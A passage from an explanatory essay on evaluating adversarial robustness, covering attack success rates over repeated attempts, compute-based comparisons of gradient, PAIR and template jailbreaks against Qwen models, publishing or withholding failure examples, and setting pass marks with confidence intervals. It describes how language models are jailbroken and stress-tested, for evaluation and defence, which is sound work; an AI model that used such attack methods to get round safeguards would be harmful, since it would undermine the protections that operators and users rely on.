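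An attack success rate measured at a single number of attempts can hide large differences between models. Suppose every request has a 10% chance of making model A fail on each attempt, while 10% of requests always make model B fail and the rest never do. Both models have a 10% attack success rate after one attempt per request, but after 20 attempts the rate is about 88% for A and still 10% for B. *Fair ASR* (2026) therefore plots the share of requests that have produced a failure against the number of calls to the target model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small test to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate, such as 90%. Its errors more often underestimate the attack, which makes the model look safer than it is.

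*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots success against computation instead, because one step of a gradient attack can take far more computation than one ready-made prompt. Reaching 50% success on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters took 20 times as much computation as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version with a gradient attack, but only 2.8 times as much with ready-made templates. An attacker would presumably choose the templates, so the gradient-attack figure makes the larger model look safer than it is. The gradient attack also had at most ten steps, compared with 250 in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, so a longer search could change the results.

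Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is not more robust just because an attack's search takes longer, say ten seconds instead of one. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that security engineers have always measured how much work a break requires, and that having to do a lot of work deters attackers. Both views are reasonable for different purposes. The effort required matters to a company worried about casual attackers, but it is no reassurance about failures that could also happen by accident. An attack can also become easier once one attacker has found a method and shared it.

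### Publishing the failures

Anyone checking a result needs the images that caused the failures, the code and ideally the exact model. Written descriptions are a poor substitute. When Athalye's team examined published defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

Publication can also help attackers, though how much depends on the failure. A pattern of pixel changes is of little use to someone who can't alter the camera's signal, but anyone can print a sticker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that few people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars, but a prankster doesn't need one. Harmful prompts for language models are even easier to reuse. Nguyen and colleagues published their 50 test requests and attack settings, but not the harmful replies.

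For the traffic signs, the company could give the developer time to fix the weakness, then publish the kinds of failure, how many of each there were, and some examples that are hard to copy onto a real sign. Independent testers could receive the full set under an agreement. Keeping the results secret also has a drawback, because other developers' models may have the same weakness and those developers would not learn of it.

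Developers may also train on published failures. This is a good way to repair a model, but it makes the images unreliable as a test. The company could publish 90 of its 180 failures and withhold the rest, keeping all versions of the same photograph in the same half. If a later model corrects 81 of the published failures (90%) but only 36 of the withheld ones (40%), the gap suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the published images. KataGo's repairs had the same problem. Testing with a new adversary is still the stronger check.

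NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with large models that handle both images and text. When test data is private, outsiders have to trust that the tester hasn't changed the test. Under a checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), teams that keep material private should explain how they store it, track its versions and allow audits. The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private images, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a file.

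### Whether a single score or pass mark is justified

A single number is easier to use than a curve with ten pages of conditions when someone has to decide whether to install the classifier. It is also easier to compare across models, which is why Ehghaghi and colleagues reduced their curves to two summary figures. Setting a pass mark in advance, as the ISO/IEC draft requires, makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

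Nguyen and colleagues argue against combining everything into one indicator, because it hides whether a model did badly through frequent failures, severe ones or cheap ones. Ehghaghi's results contain a good example. They tested Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training using three attacks:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
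| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| Average | 73% | 75% |

Safety training helped considerably against one attack and a little against another, but it made the model much more vulnerable to the third, a gradient search that needs the model's weights. Averaged over the three attacks, the model did slightly worse. A buyer who keeps the weights secret would have less reason to worry about the gradient search and might prefer the safety-trained version, while a developer who releases the weights might not.

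A general robustness score is hard to defend, but a pass mark for one product can be reasonable. The pass mark should specify the attack, budget and evaluator, and set separate limits for severe failures. Without those limits, a road-sign classifier could pass on its average score while misreading most stop signs.

The decision should also allow for uncertainty. If the limit for the traffic-sign classifier were 11%, the measured 10.0% would not be enough to pass, because the confidence interval reaches 11.4%. With about 4,000 valid images and the same share of failures, the upper end would fall to 10.9%. This version would then meet the limit against this generator, but a new version or a stronger generator would require another test.
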